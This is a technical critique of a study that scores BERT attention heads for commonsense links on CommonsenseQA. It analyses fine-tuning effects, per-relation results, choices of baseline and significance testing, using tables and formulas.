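*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses the similarity between vectors to measure lexical identity across BERT's layers. The measure falls from 0.662 in layer 0 to 0.225 in layer 9, rises to 0.360 in layer 10 and ends at 0.209. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in large language models, where token identity is easiest to read in the earliest layers, partly recovers after the middle, and fades again near the top. A head profile that rises and falls is therefore not unusual, and the layers don't progress steadily from representing words to representing meaning.

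### What fine-tuning changes

Training on CommonsenseQA raises the average head accuracy of every layer, but by very different amounts. The largest increases are in layers 3 to 5:

- layer 5 rises by 10.1 points, from 4.34% to 14.41%;
- layer 4 rises by 8.6 points, from 10.46% to 19.09%;
- layer 3 rises by 7.2 points, from 7.43% to 14.59%.

These three layers account for 42% of the total increase over all twelve. Afterward, only layer 7 is still below chance. In layer 5, the average for the eleven heads other than the best rises from 3.5% to 12.7%, so the gain isn't due to one outstanding head. Layer 0 rises by only 0.1 points.

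After fine-tuning, the best heads in layers 3 to 5 gain between 12.6 and 20.1 points, but the best head gets slightly worse in four other layers, losing 0.6 points in layer 0, 1.3 in layer 6, 0.5 in layer 9 and 1.8 in layer 10. Fine-tuning thus mostly improves heads that did not already attend to the question concept, and does little for those that were already good at it. The small declines may not mean much, because Cui and colleagues publish head accuracies from only one of their five fine-tuning runs, which leaves the variation between runs unclear.

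They interpret the overall rise as evidence that supervised training strengthens structured commonsense knowledge. The same figures could also mean that the model has only learned which words tend to be question concepts, and that more heads now attend to those words whatever the answer.

Of the concept pairs in the test data, 15.78% also occur in the training data. If Cui and colleagues counted one pair per question, that is 181 of the 1,147 questions.

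The paper's inference that strong links come mainly from pretraining is sound for the best heads. The raw model reaches 46.82% without having seen any CommonsenseQA training questions. Even in the fine-tuned model, repeated pairs can't account for the accuracy of head 8-7. If all five candidates of the 181 questions with repeated pairs produced hits, the head would still be right in 39.7% of the remaining cases, nearly four times chance.

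The overlap is a much greater concern for the increase after fine-tuning. The average head gains about 5 points, and repeated pairs make up three times that share of the data, so the whole gain could in principle come from pairs that the model saw in training. Recomputing the accuracies on the 966 questions whose pairs don't occur in the training set would test this without a new experiment.

### Results by relation

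Cui and colleagues also report the best head for each ConceptNet relation with at least nine questions. The figures are for the fine-tuned model only.

| Relation | Questions | Best head | Its accuracy | Average of 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 574 | 8-7 | 55.85 | 18.42 |
| Causes | 162 | 8-7 | 55.93 | 18.91 |
| CapableOf | 104 | 8-1 | 47.88 | 14.71 |
| Antonym | 83 | 4-3 | 52.53 | 10.97 |
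| HasPrerequisite | 41 | 9-8 | 54.15 | 18.93 |
| HasSubevent | 34 | 9-0 | 55.29 | 18.74 |
| Desires | 27 | 8-1 | 40.00 | 7.92 |
| CausesDesire | 27 | 4-0 | 48.89 | 14.28 |
| PartOf | 22 | 9-0 | 59.09 | 18.56 |
| HasProperty | 20 | 9-1 | 54.00 | 15.12 |
| MotivatedByGoal | 18 | 9-7 | 75.56 | 24.31 |
| HasA | 9 | 8-1 | 68.89 | 22.10 |
| RelatedTo | 9 | 9-0 | 62.22 | 18.44 |

Eight different heads are each best for at least one of the thirteen relations, and none is best for all of them. Cui and colleagues conclude that certain heads capture specific commonsense relations, much as Clark and colleagues found that different heads capture different grammatical relations. Cui and colleagues write that no head in the raw model does well on every relation either, but they publish no figures for it.

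Accuracy varies substantially by relation. Head 8-7 answers 55.9% of the AtLocation and Causes questions correctly when the two are combined. Subtracting those hits from its overall total leaves about 37% on the other eleven relations. The heads listed for those eleven average about 53%, each on its own relation's questions. Part of the gap between 37% and 53% is an artefact, since the best of 144 heads on nine or twenty questions will score well partly by luck.

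Antonym stands out most because its average accuracy over all heads, 10.97%, is barely above chance, yet head 4-3 is right more than half the time. That head does much better on antonyms than on the questions as a whole, where its accuracy is at most 38.89%, the figure for the best head in layer 4. Recognizing opposites depends on the meanings of two words and needs little context, which would suit a lower layer. CausesDesire doesn't fit this pattern, because it links a situation to what a person then wants, and its best head is also in layer 4.

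The best heads for the remaining eleven relations are all in layers 8 and 9. Layer 0 doesn't lead on any relation, although its best head reaches 45.55% overall after fine-tuning. Layer 0 may do moderately well on every relation, as a general preference for content words would. The pattern may also be an effect of fine-tuning, which raised accuracy in layer 8 and left it unchanged in layer 0. The same table for the raw model would help decide between these explanations.

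A clear difference between relations may not reflect different knowledge. Workers probably phrased questions about causes differently from questions about places, and the question concept may be a noun in one group and a verb phrase in the other. A head that responds to wording or part of speech would appear to specialise in a relation. The paper also compares every relation with the same chance level of 10.53%, although chance depends on the length of the questions and of the concepts in them.

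### Results on plain sentences

In the OMCS and Wikipedia sentences, a head scores a hit if one concept of the linked pair attends most to the other.

| Data | Chance | Best head, raw | Best head, fine-tuned | Average head, raw | Average head, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10.53 | 46.82 | 49.22 | 12.38 | 17.35 |
| OMCS | 24.11 | 88.48 | 89.14 | 37.82 | 39.52 |
| Wikipedia | 6.22 | 40.24 | 43.53 | 13.19 | 13.48 |

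In the raw model, the best head finds the concept in 88.48% of OMCS sentences and 40.24% of Wikipedia sentences. Relative to chance, however, the best head does better on Wikipedia, where it is 6.5 times as accurate, than on CommonsenseQA (4.4 times) or the short OMCS sentences (3.7 times).

Cui and colleagues see these results as consistent with those on CommonsenseQA. The new results are stronger in one respect, because the average head is clearly above chance on both collections even before fine-tuning. But plain sentences also make the task easier to solve by grammar. In a sentence such as "Birds can fly", the two concepts are the subject and the verb, whereas in CommonsenseQA the answer is outside the question and has no grammatical connection to it. Since BERT has heads that find direct objects and other grammatical partners with high accuracy, some of the hits on plain sentences probably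 come from grammar.

Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA improves the average head by 5.0 points on CommonsenseQA, but by only 1.7 on the plain sentences from OMCS and 0.3 on those from Wikipedia. If the training had strengthened commonsense links in general, the average head should have improved on the other text as well. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the format or vocabulary of the questions, which supports the less generous reading of the rise in layers 3 to 5. The best head gains 3.3 points on Wikipedia, so some of the improvement carries over, at least in one head.

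For OMCS and Wikipedia, Cui and colleagues report only the accuracy of the best of the 144 heads and the average over all of them, without naming the best head or its layer. The published figures are compatible with a best head in any layer, so these larger collections add no evidence about where in BERT the links are.

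## Choosing the baseline

Head 9-0 of the raw model finds the question concept in 46.82% of cases. Whether that is high depends on what a head without commonsense knowledge would score, which can be estimated with different baselines. The uniform baseline tests whether the head does better than picking question words at random. The random-weights baseline tests whether training made a difference. The positional baseline tests whether attending to the right position, regardless of the words, would be enough. Testing for commonsense links requires a stricter control, because a head could pick out the most important word in a question regardless of the answer.

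### Random choice

Cui and colleagues compare all their head accuracies with the uniform baseline. If a head's weights were random, each of the $|Q|$ tokens in the question would have the same chance, $1/|Q|$, of getting the largest one. The head scores a hit if the largest weight falls on any of the $|C|$ tokens of the question concept, so the chance of a hit is $|C|/|Q|$. The baseline is the average over all cases:

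$$\mathrm{acc}^{\mathrm{uniform}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|C_d|}{|Q_d|}$$

"Where does a wild bird usually live?" has eight tokens, including the question mark, and "bird" is one of them, so the chance of picking it at random is 12.5%. If the concept were "wild bird", the chance would be 25%.

The published averages are higher than one divided by the average length, which the third column of this table adds:

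| Data | Average length | One divided by average length | Published baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 13.18 | 7.59% | 10.53% |
| OMCS | 7.63 | 13.11% | 24.11% |
| Wikipedia | 16.40 | 6.10% | 6.22% |

Part of the difference comes from concepts with more than one token. The rest comes from variation in question length, because short questions raise the average chance more than long ones lower it. For example, two questions of 6 and 20 tokens have an average length of 13, which would give a chance of 7.7% for a one-token concept, but the average of their individual chances is 10.8%.

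The 6.22% baseline for Wikipedia looks too low. Even if every concept were a single token, sentence lengths would need a standard deviation of only about 2.3 tokens to produce it, which is implausible for encyclopedia text. Perhaps Cui and colleagues counted length differently in the two columns. If the true baseline is higher, the average head's 13.19% on Wikipedia is less impressive than it seems.

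The baseline and the hit test must also use the same concept length. The paper's baseline formula takes the length as $e_s - b_s$, which leaves out position $e_s$, while its hit test includes that position. If the code has the same mismatch, a head can score on one more token per concept than the baseline counts, and chance on CommonsenseQA would be at least 18.1% instead of 10.53%. The raw model's average head, at 12.38%, would then be well below chance. The code probably avoids this error, but anyone reusing the method should check for it.

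### Fixed habits and the middle layers

The averages in layers 3 to 8 of the raw model are below chance, with a low of 4.34% in layer 5, so the heads there tend to favour words other than the question concept.

Clark and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind when they ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads gave more than half their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. These nine heads are spread over layers 1 to 8 in the paper's numbering.

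A previous-token head would score close to zero in the commonsense test. The token before "countryside" is SEP, which the scoring leaves out, so the head's prediction depends on the little attention that reaches the question. If that attention falls off with distance, the question mark gets the most because it is the nearest question token. The head would then return "?" for every question and never score a hit. A head that attends mostly to punctuation would do equally badly.

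Such heads would have to be common to explain the figures. If seven of the 12 heads in layer 5 never picked the question concept and the other five picked at random, the layer would average 4.39%, close to the published 4.34%. Nine strongly positional heads are too few to produce this effect in six layers. The heads that attend to full stops and commas don't explain it either, because they are mostly near the top of the network, where average accuracy is above chance. Another possible explanation is that middle-layer heads give nearly all their attention to SEP, and that the tiny weights left for the question follow position. A list of the words each head returns most often would show which explanation is right, but Cui and colleagues don't publish one.

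These tendencies also make the effect of fine-tuning harder to interpret. Layer 5 gains 10.1 points, but the first 6.2 only bring it up to the uniform baseline. Heads would gain that much without any commonsense knowledge if they switched from returning the question mark to picking words at random.

### Random weights

For the random-weights baseline, a researcher repeats the whole analysis on a second BERT with the same design but random numbers instead of trained weights.

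*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why this comparison is useful. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

The paper repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The analysis averaged the token vectors of each sentence in every layer. Some components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at the usual 5% level, though correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove these results, according to the paper. A simple probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal vectors, also predicted the sentiment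 better than chance. Because the network was untrained, neither result could reflect knowledge acquired in training.

A larger test in the same paper compares pretrained BERT-base with 100 random versions of it. With 1,000 review sentences, probes on every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did better than the random versions. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. The input vectors identify the word at each position, much of that information survives the random layers, and a probe can learn which words are usually nouns.

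Full randomisation is only one of several null models that the paper proposes. A null model keeps some properties of the real one and destroys others. The paper doesn't discuss scoring heads for commonsense links, but most of its null models would carry over to that task:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score in the real BERT would show |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | the design of the network | training matters somewhere |
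| All layers random, input vectors trained | the word and position vectors | the layers add something to the input vectors |
| One layer random | all the other trained layers | that layer's own weights matter |
| Partly trained model | the earlier part of training | later training strengthens the link |
| Shuffled labels | the trained model, with a random question word marked as the concept | the head prefers the concept to other question words |

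Shuffling the labels would give roughly the uniform baseline again. Randomising one layer at a time is the most useful baseline for mapping the network, because it tests each layer separately. For layer 0, it would also show whether the high average of 22.95% depends on the layer's trained queries and keys or the trained input vectors are enough.

The paper's test of geographical knowledge in Pythia-160M, a small language model, shows how much the input vectors matter. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's vectors for their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through random layers, they still explained about 38% at the top. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so near the top, but much of the geographical information that the probes found in them was already in the input vectors.

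Researchers have found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's vectors down into features people can interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the vectors of Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, a language model could explain the features of the random networks about as well as those of the trained ones. The features still differed in kind, since those of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, even in the upper layers. A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), tests the autoencoders themselves. With parts of them fixed at or near random values, they scored 0.87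 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 when fully trained.

Random weights are a demanding baseline for probes and autoencoders because both are trained on the random network's vectors and can learn to use the word identity in them. Scoring a head involves no training, so a random head can't use word identity in the same way. A random network has no systematic bias towards the question concept, so the average over many random heads should be close to the uniform baseline. The best random head should score higher, because each head happens to give more weight to certain words and positions, and does so in every question. The random-weights baseline is therefore more informative for the best head than for the average.

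Other heads of the same trained model can also serve as a baseline, but the result depends on how the researcher chooses them. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected heads in image-and-text models with random heads from the same layers, and then with random heads that also give a similar amount of attention to the image. One set of selected heads had a stronger effect than every random draw matched by both layer and image attention, but at least one draw matched only by layer had an equal or stronger effect.

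### Fixed positions

Word position alone is enough to identify many grammatical relations. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) compared heads with a random network and a positional rule. They used BERT-large, which has 16 heads in each layer, and took the most-attended word as a head's guess, as Clark and colleagues had. They counted a guess as correct if the two words were grammatically linked, whichever depended on the other. For each relation, they reported the result for the best of the 384 heads.

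Their positional rule always picks the word at the most common distance for the relation. For the random-weights baseline, they scored BERT-large with random weights in the same way as the trained model. The last two columns of this table are differences calculated from their figures.

| Relation | Best head | Random weights | Positional rule | Gain over random weights | Gain over positional rule |
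|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 11.8 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 5.0 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 11.1 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 5.3 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 16.8 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 20.3 |
| Object | 86.4 | 12.9 | 40.5 | 73.5 | 45.9 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 12.6 | 56.7 | 83.7 | 39.6 |

For adverbial modifiers, such as "often" in "she often sings", the best head scores 51 points above the random-weights baseline but only 5 above the positional rule. Training clearly changed the head, but most of what it learned could be as simple as attending to a neighbouring word. For objects, the best head scores 46 points above the positional rule, so position can explain only part of its score.

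The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. BERT seems to capture adjectival modifiers much better than subjects when compared with random weights, but the order flips by a wide margin when the baseline is the positional rule. When Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from a head's attention instead of taking single guesses, BERT no longer beat the positional rule on either kind of modifier.

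Clark and colleagues report an even more extreme case in BERT-base. Their best head for noun compounds, such as "stock market", is right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a rule that always picks the next word. Without that baseline, the head would appear to specialize in compounds.

Cui and colleagues describe their method as similar to those in both these studies, but they report neither a positional nor a random-weights baseline. Either baseline could change their accuracy profile, especially in layer 0, which has direct access to the position of every token.

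In CommonsenseQA, the distance from the answer to the question concept depends on how long the question is, so a researcher should also try positional rules that count from the start of the question. In "Where does a wild bird usually live?", the concept is the fifth token from the start and the fourth from the end. In "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?", it is the seventh from the start and the ninth from the end, so no single position works for both. The researcher should choose the position that works best on the 9,741 training questions and then apply it to the 1,147 test questions, so that the rule is not chosen using the data that scores it.

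A fixed rule may still miss a head with a looser preference, such as one for the middle of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this kind of problem in probes by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. A probe that has learned only position then does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 of the paper's main probes passed this test.

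The same idea works for heads. Suppose a head returns the fifth token in 40% of the questions where that token is the concept. If it also returns the fifth token in 38% of the questions where the concept is elsewhere, it is responding almost entirely to position. If it does so in only 10% of them, it must be responding to something about the word. This comparison needs only the attention weights the researcher has already saved.

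### Controls for commonsense links

A head that passes the positional tests may still be responding to the kind of word rather than its connection with the answer. The simplest control is to pick a content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb) at random. The bird question has four content words, "wild", "bird", "usually" and "live", so the chance of a hit rises from 12.5% to 25%. In the river question, seven of the 15 tokens are content words, so the chance rises from about 7% to about 14%.

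If about half of all question tokens are content words, as in these two examples, the baseline for the whole dataset would be roughly 21%. In the raw model, only layers 0 and 10 average above that, by one or two points. The other four layers that the paper marks as significantly better than chance would fall below it. The best head, at 46.82%, would still score more than twice the baseline.

A slightly more complex rule, picking the first noun in the question, could rival even the best head. It gives the right result in both examples without using the answer. It would fail when the concept is a verb or an adjective, and nobody has published its score on the 1,147 questions. Researchers could compute that score with a standard part-of-speech tagger, and should do so before treating 46.82% as a sign of commonsense knowledge.

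The fine-tuned model should be compared with a version of this rule that has learned from the same training data. For each word, the researcher calculates the share of training questions containing it in which it is the question concept. Given a new question, the rule picks the word with the highest share. If the rule is about as accurate as the fine-tuned heads, fine-tuning may have taught them only which words tend to be question concepts.

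All these rules try to imitate a head that ignores the answer. A more direct approach is to change the answer and see whether the head's choice changes. The candidates with no ConceptNet link to the question concept make this possible without any new data. The control is the difference between a head's accuracy on linked candidates and its accuracy on unlinked ones:

$$\Delta^{m,n} = \mathrm{acc}^{m,n}_{\mathrm{linked}} - \mathrm{acc}^{m,n}_{\mathrm{unlinked}}$$

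Both terms use the same questions, so position, sentence length and the prominence of the concept affect both and largely cancel out. If two-fifths of the candidates are unlinked, an overall accuracy of 46.82% could come from about 47% in both groups, which would be no evidence of a commonsense link. It could also come from 60% for linked candidates and 27% for unlinked ones, which would be strong evidence.

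This control may make the difference between the two groups of candidates too small, because ConceptNet is incomplete and workers wrote their extra wrong answers to be plausible. For example, a worker added "stream" to the river question, although it is obviously related to "river". A head with real commonsense knowledge might therefore connect both groups to the concept. The researcher should also look up every added candidate in ConceptNet, because Talmor and colleagues' account suggests that at least one of the two usually has a link there.

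Using answers from other questions avoids most of this. For example, the researcher could pair the bird question with "bridge" and check whether the head still returns "bird". Correct answers alone give more than 1.3 million such pairs across the 1,147 questions, so a random sample is enough, though BERT has to process each new pair.

*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) tests a language model with an added attention mechanism for concepts from a knowledge graph. After training, the mechanism gave each relevant concept 3.5 times as much attention as each irrelevant one. This preference was unchanged when the concepts were swapped between questions, so it came from the concepts themselves and from a relevance score supplied with them. Without the swap, the preference would have looked like good evidence that the mechanism was using the question.

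Removing the part of the input that should matter also gives a useful baseline for tests of whole models. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher only the candidate answers to several commonsense tests, without the questions. On PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, Gopher scored 80.5% with the question and 73.2% without it, a gain of 30.5 points over random guessing but only 7.3 over the answer-only baseline. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it scored 71.1% with the full input and 50.8% with only the answers. The answer-only score was about the same as guessing, so nearly all of the gain depended on the rest of the sentence.

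### Word co-occurrence

A head whose choice does depend on the answer may have learned only that two words often appear together. Cui and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In their Wikipedia count, the question concept ranked first in only 1.85% of cases. They also used the same documents to compare the five candidates for each question. The correct answer appeared with the question concept more often than the other candidates did in 18.2% of questions, slightly less than the 20% expected from guessing.

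The first check excludes one simple explanation. A head that always returned the question word with the highest raw count would score about 2%, so the best heads must be doing something else. To correct for how common each word is, a researcher can use the share of a word's documents that also contain the answer. With $n(w)$ for the number of documents that contain the word $w$, and $n(w,a)$ for the number that contain both $w$ and the answer $a$, this is

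$$\mathrm{rate}(w,a) = \frac{n(w,a)}{n(w)}$$

The rate is the share of documents containing a question word that also contain the answer. For a given answer, it ranks the question words in the same order as pointwise mutual information, the standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than by chance. In an invented example, "a" occurs in 900,000 documents, 9,000 of which contain "countryside", and "bird" occurs in 20,000, 900 of which contain "countryside". The raw count is ten times higher for "a", but the rate is higher for "bird", at 4.5% against 1%. Very rare words can get a high rate by chance, so the researcher should also set a minimum number of documents in which a question word must occur.

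A meaningful co-occurrence baseline would be the share of cases in which the question concept has the highest rate. It could be far higher than 1.85%, and Cui and colleagues' results don't rule out that it would match the best heads.

Their second check tests whether a model could answer the questions by co-occurrence. It rules out the strategy of picking the candidate with the highest raw co-occurrence count for the question concept. This strategy scores low partly because Talmor and colleagues gave every question at least three candidates linked to the same concept. The check does not cover associations with the other words in the question. For example, "countryside" might occur more often with "wild" than "cage" does, and a model could use that to choose correctly.

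A head that matched the co-occurrence baseline could still encode useful information, but a researcher could get the same information by counting how often words occur together. To claim that the head has learned more than this, the researcher should show that its attention favours linked concepts even among word pairs that occur together equally often.

Models trained on gene activity in single cells present a similar difficulty. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests whether attention between two genes shows that one regulates the other, and finds that it mainly reflects which genes are active together. The analysis uses a statistical model to predict attention from gene activity, then examines only what the prediction leaves unexplained. The equivalent for BERT would be to predict a head's attention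 from co-occurrence and test whether the remainder still separates linked from unlinked candidates.

The same study also compares its results with 200 randomly rewired networks in which every gene keeps its original number of links. This baseline would suit ConceptNet too, because some concepts have far more links than others. If a head simply attends more to well-connected concepts such as "bird", it should do as well on a rewired graph as on the real one.

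### Control tasks for trained parts

Probes need an additional baseline, because a probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a second task with meaningless labels. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "bird" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence. Nothing about language can help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the tag of each word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

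$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{real task}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model than BERT. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random tags with 71.2% accuracy, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of its answers.

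Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there, which helps them memorise. A map of knowledge by layer could therefore peak where words are easiest to recognise, even if that layer holds no more of the knowledge being studied.

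The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task always comes from the probe and never from the vectors it reads. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe learned random part-of-speech tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best in this respect.

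Head accuracy in the raw model needs no control task, since nothing is trained to find the question concept. Fine-tuning does need one, because it adjusts all of BERT's weights on questions that resemble the test questions. A suitable control would fine-tune a second copy of BERT on the same questions with the answers shuffled, so that the candidate marked correct is random, and then score its heads. If average accuracy also rose from 12.38% to about 17% in this copy, the increase would come from exposure to the questions, not from learning which answers are right. If it stayed near 12%, the increase in the original fine-tuned model would have to come from training on the correct answers, although its heads could still have learned which words tend to be question concepts.

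## Testing whether a head or layer beats chance

Cui and colleagues report two statistically significant results for the raw model. In the main text, the best head in every layer beats the uniform baseline of 10.53%. In the appendix, the average head beats it in six of the 12 layers. A footnote gives a t-test with p ≤ 0.01 but doesn't state what counted as one observation.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one if only chance were at work. The t-test derives it from the gap between an average and the baseline:

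$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - 10.53}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of *n* observations in percent, and *s* is their standard deviation. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far a sample's average tends to fall from the true average. For a layer, *n* could be 12 heads, 1,147 questions, or 5,735 cases if each question's five candidates count separately.

### Heads or cases

The published accuracies show that the unit was not the head. The following calculation, like the others in this section, is arithmetic on the paper's tables. Layer 1 has a mark for significance, with an average of 11.09% and a best head at 27.64%. With the 12 heads as observations, their spread is smallest if the other eleven all have the same accuracy, 9.59%. If *d* is the distance from the average to the best head, then

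$$s^2 \ge \frac{1}{11}\left[d^2 + 11\left(\frac{d}{11}\right)^2\right] = \frac{12\,d^2}{121}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{12}} \ge \frac{d}{11}$$

For layer 1, *d* is 16.55 points and the standard error is at least 1.50 points. The layer is only 0.56 points above the baseline, so *t* is at most 0.37. With 12 observations, a one-sided p of 0.01 requires 2.72. The same bound for all six marked layers is:

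| Layer | Points above baseline | Smallest possible standard error | Largest possible *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.94 | 1.63 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 11.69 | 1.69 | 6.91 |
| 9 | 8.15 | 2.56 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 12.42 | 2.11 | 5.89 |

Layers 1, 2 and 11 are marked as passing the test, as are layers 3, 5, 6 and 8 of the fine-tuned model. None of them could have passed if the test had used heads as its unit, so it must have used cases.

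The paper's significance test probably counted all five candidates of each question. If each choice by layer 1's 12 heads on the 1,147 questions is a separate observation, *t* is about 2.1 and p is about 0.018, which is too high for the significance mark. If all 5,735 candidates are counted instead, *t* is about 4.7. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the paper's percentages fit counts out of 5,735, although the calculation assumes that the heads' hits are unrelated.

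A test over cases shows whether these 12 heads would, on average, beat 10.53% on more questions of the same kind. It doesn't show that heads in layer 1 generally do so. With so many observations, even a lead of 0.3 points would be significant at the 0.01 level. Layer 1 could therefore be marked significant even if only one head does well and the rest do no better than chance.

### The best of 144 random heads

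The 10.53% baseline is too low for judging the best heads, because it is what a single random head would get, and the best of many random heads would beat it by luck.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error of one random head. With 1,147 independent cases it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1053 \times 0.8947}{1147}} = 0.0091$$

or 0.91 percentage points. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.64 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 144 random heads would therefore score about 10.53 + 2.64 × 0.91 = 12.9%.

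Head 9-0 scores 46.82%, which is 37 standard errors above even this higher figure, so luck in picking the best head can't explain its score. Outside layer 5, the best head in each layer scores at least 24.10%, so luck can't explain those scores either.

The best head in layer 5 scores 13.22%, 2.97 standard errors above the uniform baseline. The probability that a single random head would score at least this high is about 0.0015 by the normal approximation, or 0.002 by the exact binomial formula. For the best of 12 random heads, the probability is about 0.02, and for the best of 144, it is about 0.2. The probability for 12 heads is the right one for testing the claim that layer 5's best head beats chance, and it is above the paper's threshold of 0.01.

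These results rest on three assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If all 5,735 were, the standard error would fall to 0.41 points, the best of 144 random heads would score about 11.6%, and layer 5's best head would pass easily.
- The heads are independent. Real heads in the same model probably resemble each other to some extent, which makes the best of 144 less extreme.
- Every head without commonsense knowledge picks question words uniformly.

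The last assumption is the least realistic. Fixed attention patterns, such as attending to a certain position, give each head its own expected accuracy, so picking the best head favours one whose pattern happens to match the correct answers most often. If these patterns alone spread the heads' true accuracies around 10.53% with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 144 heads would score about 24%, as high as the best heads of layers 3 and 4 in the raw model. More data would not lower this figure, because the patterns would work equally well on new questions.

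### Small relations

Luck matters most for relations with few questions. The last column of this table gives the median score of the best of 144 random heads, assuming each question counts as one case and chance is 10.53% for every relation.

| Questions | Number | Reported best head (fine-tuned) | Best of 144 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,147 | 49.22% | 13% |
| AtLocation | 574 | 55.85% | 14% |
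| Antonym | 83 | 52.53% | about 20% |
| Desires | 27 | 40.00% | 30% |
| HasA | 9 | 68.89% | 44% |

For HasA, the best of 144 random heads gets at least four of the nine questions right in 77% of such draws, and at least five in 15%. The reported 68.89% is 31 hits out of 45, equivalent to 6.2 questions out of nine. That is well above the 44% that the best random head typically scores, but HasA is one of 13 relations, so a high score could have turned up in any of 1,872 combinations of head and relation. Multiplying the probability for one head by 1,872 gives about 0.16 for six questions out of nine and 0.008 for seven, so the result for HasA is borderline.

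RelatedTo (equivalent to 5.6 out of 9) and Desires (10.8 out of 27) fail at the 0.05 level under the same strict rule, whether the count is rounded up or down. The other ten relations pass. Treating the five candidates as independent would make all the results look stronger. For HasA, the best of 144 random heads would then get only about 11 of 45 cases (24%) right.

If a relation passes the test, we know only that some head beats chance on it. To support the paper's claim that certain heads capture specific relations, we also need to compare heads. For instance, head 8-1 should beat head 8-7 on HasA questions that weren't used to select head 8-1, but nine questions are too few to test this.

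### Grouping the five candidates

The five candidates of a question share the same words and the same question concept. If a head ignores the answer, it returns the same word for all five, and the five cases carry no more information than one. The standard formula for clustered data expresses this through the correlation $\rho$ between the hits within a question:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{5735}{1 + 4\rho}$$

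As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the effective number of independent cases falls from 5,735 to 1,912 to 1,147, and the standard error of a random head rises from 0.41 to 0.70 to 0.91 points.

The result for layer 5 depends on this correlation. After correction for 12 heads, its best head fails the test at the 0.01 level only if $\rho$ is above about 0.85. A value that high would mean that the head's choice hardly depends on the answer.

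The simplest solution is to average the five hits for each question, which gives a score of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The researcher then runs the test on the 1,147 question scores. Their standard deviation already reflects the correlation, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it separately. Questions that share a question concept are also related, so a stricter analysis groups them by concept.

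### Choosing and testing on different questions

A researcher can remove the advantage of picking the best of many heads by choosing the head on one set of questions and scoring it on another, most simply by splitting the questions in half. All candidates for a question must stay in the same half, and preferably so should all questions about the same concept. Because the test then involves only one head, its accuracy needs no correction for the other 143.

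This makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 574 test questions, the standard error for a head scoring near 47% is about 2.1 points instead of 1.5, which is still small next to a 36-point lead over the baseline. For the raw model, which never trained on CommonsenseQA, it is better to choose the best head on the 9,741 training questions, filtered in the same way, and test it on all 1,147 others. The training questions are unsuitable for the fine-tuned model because it has already learned from them.

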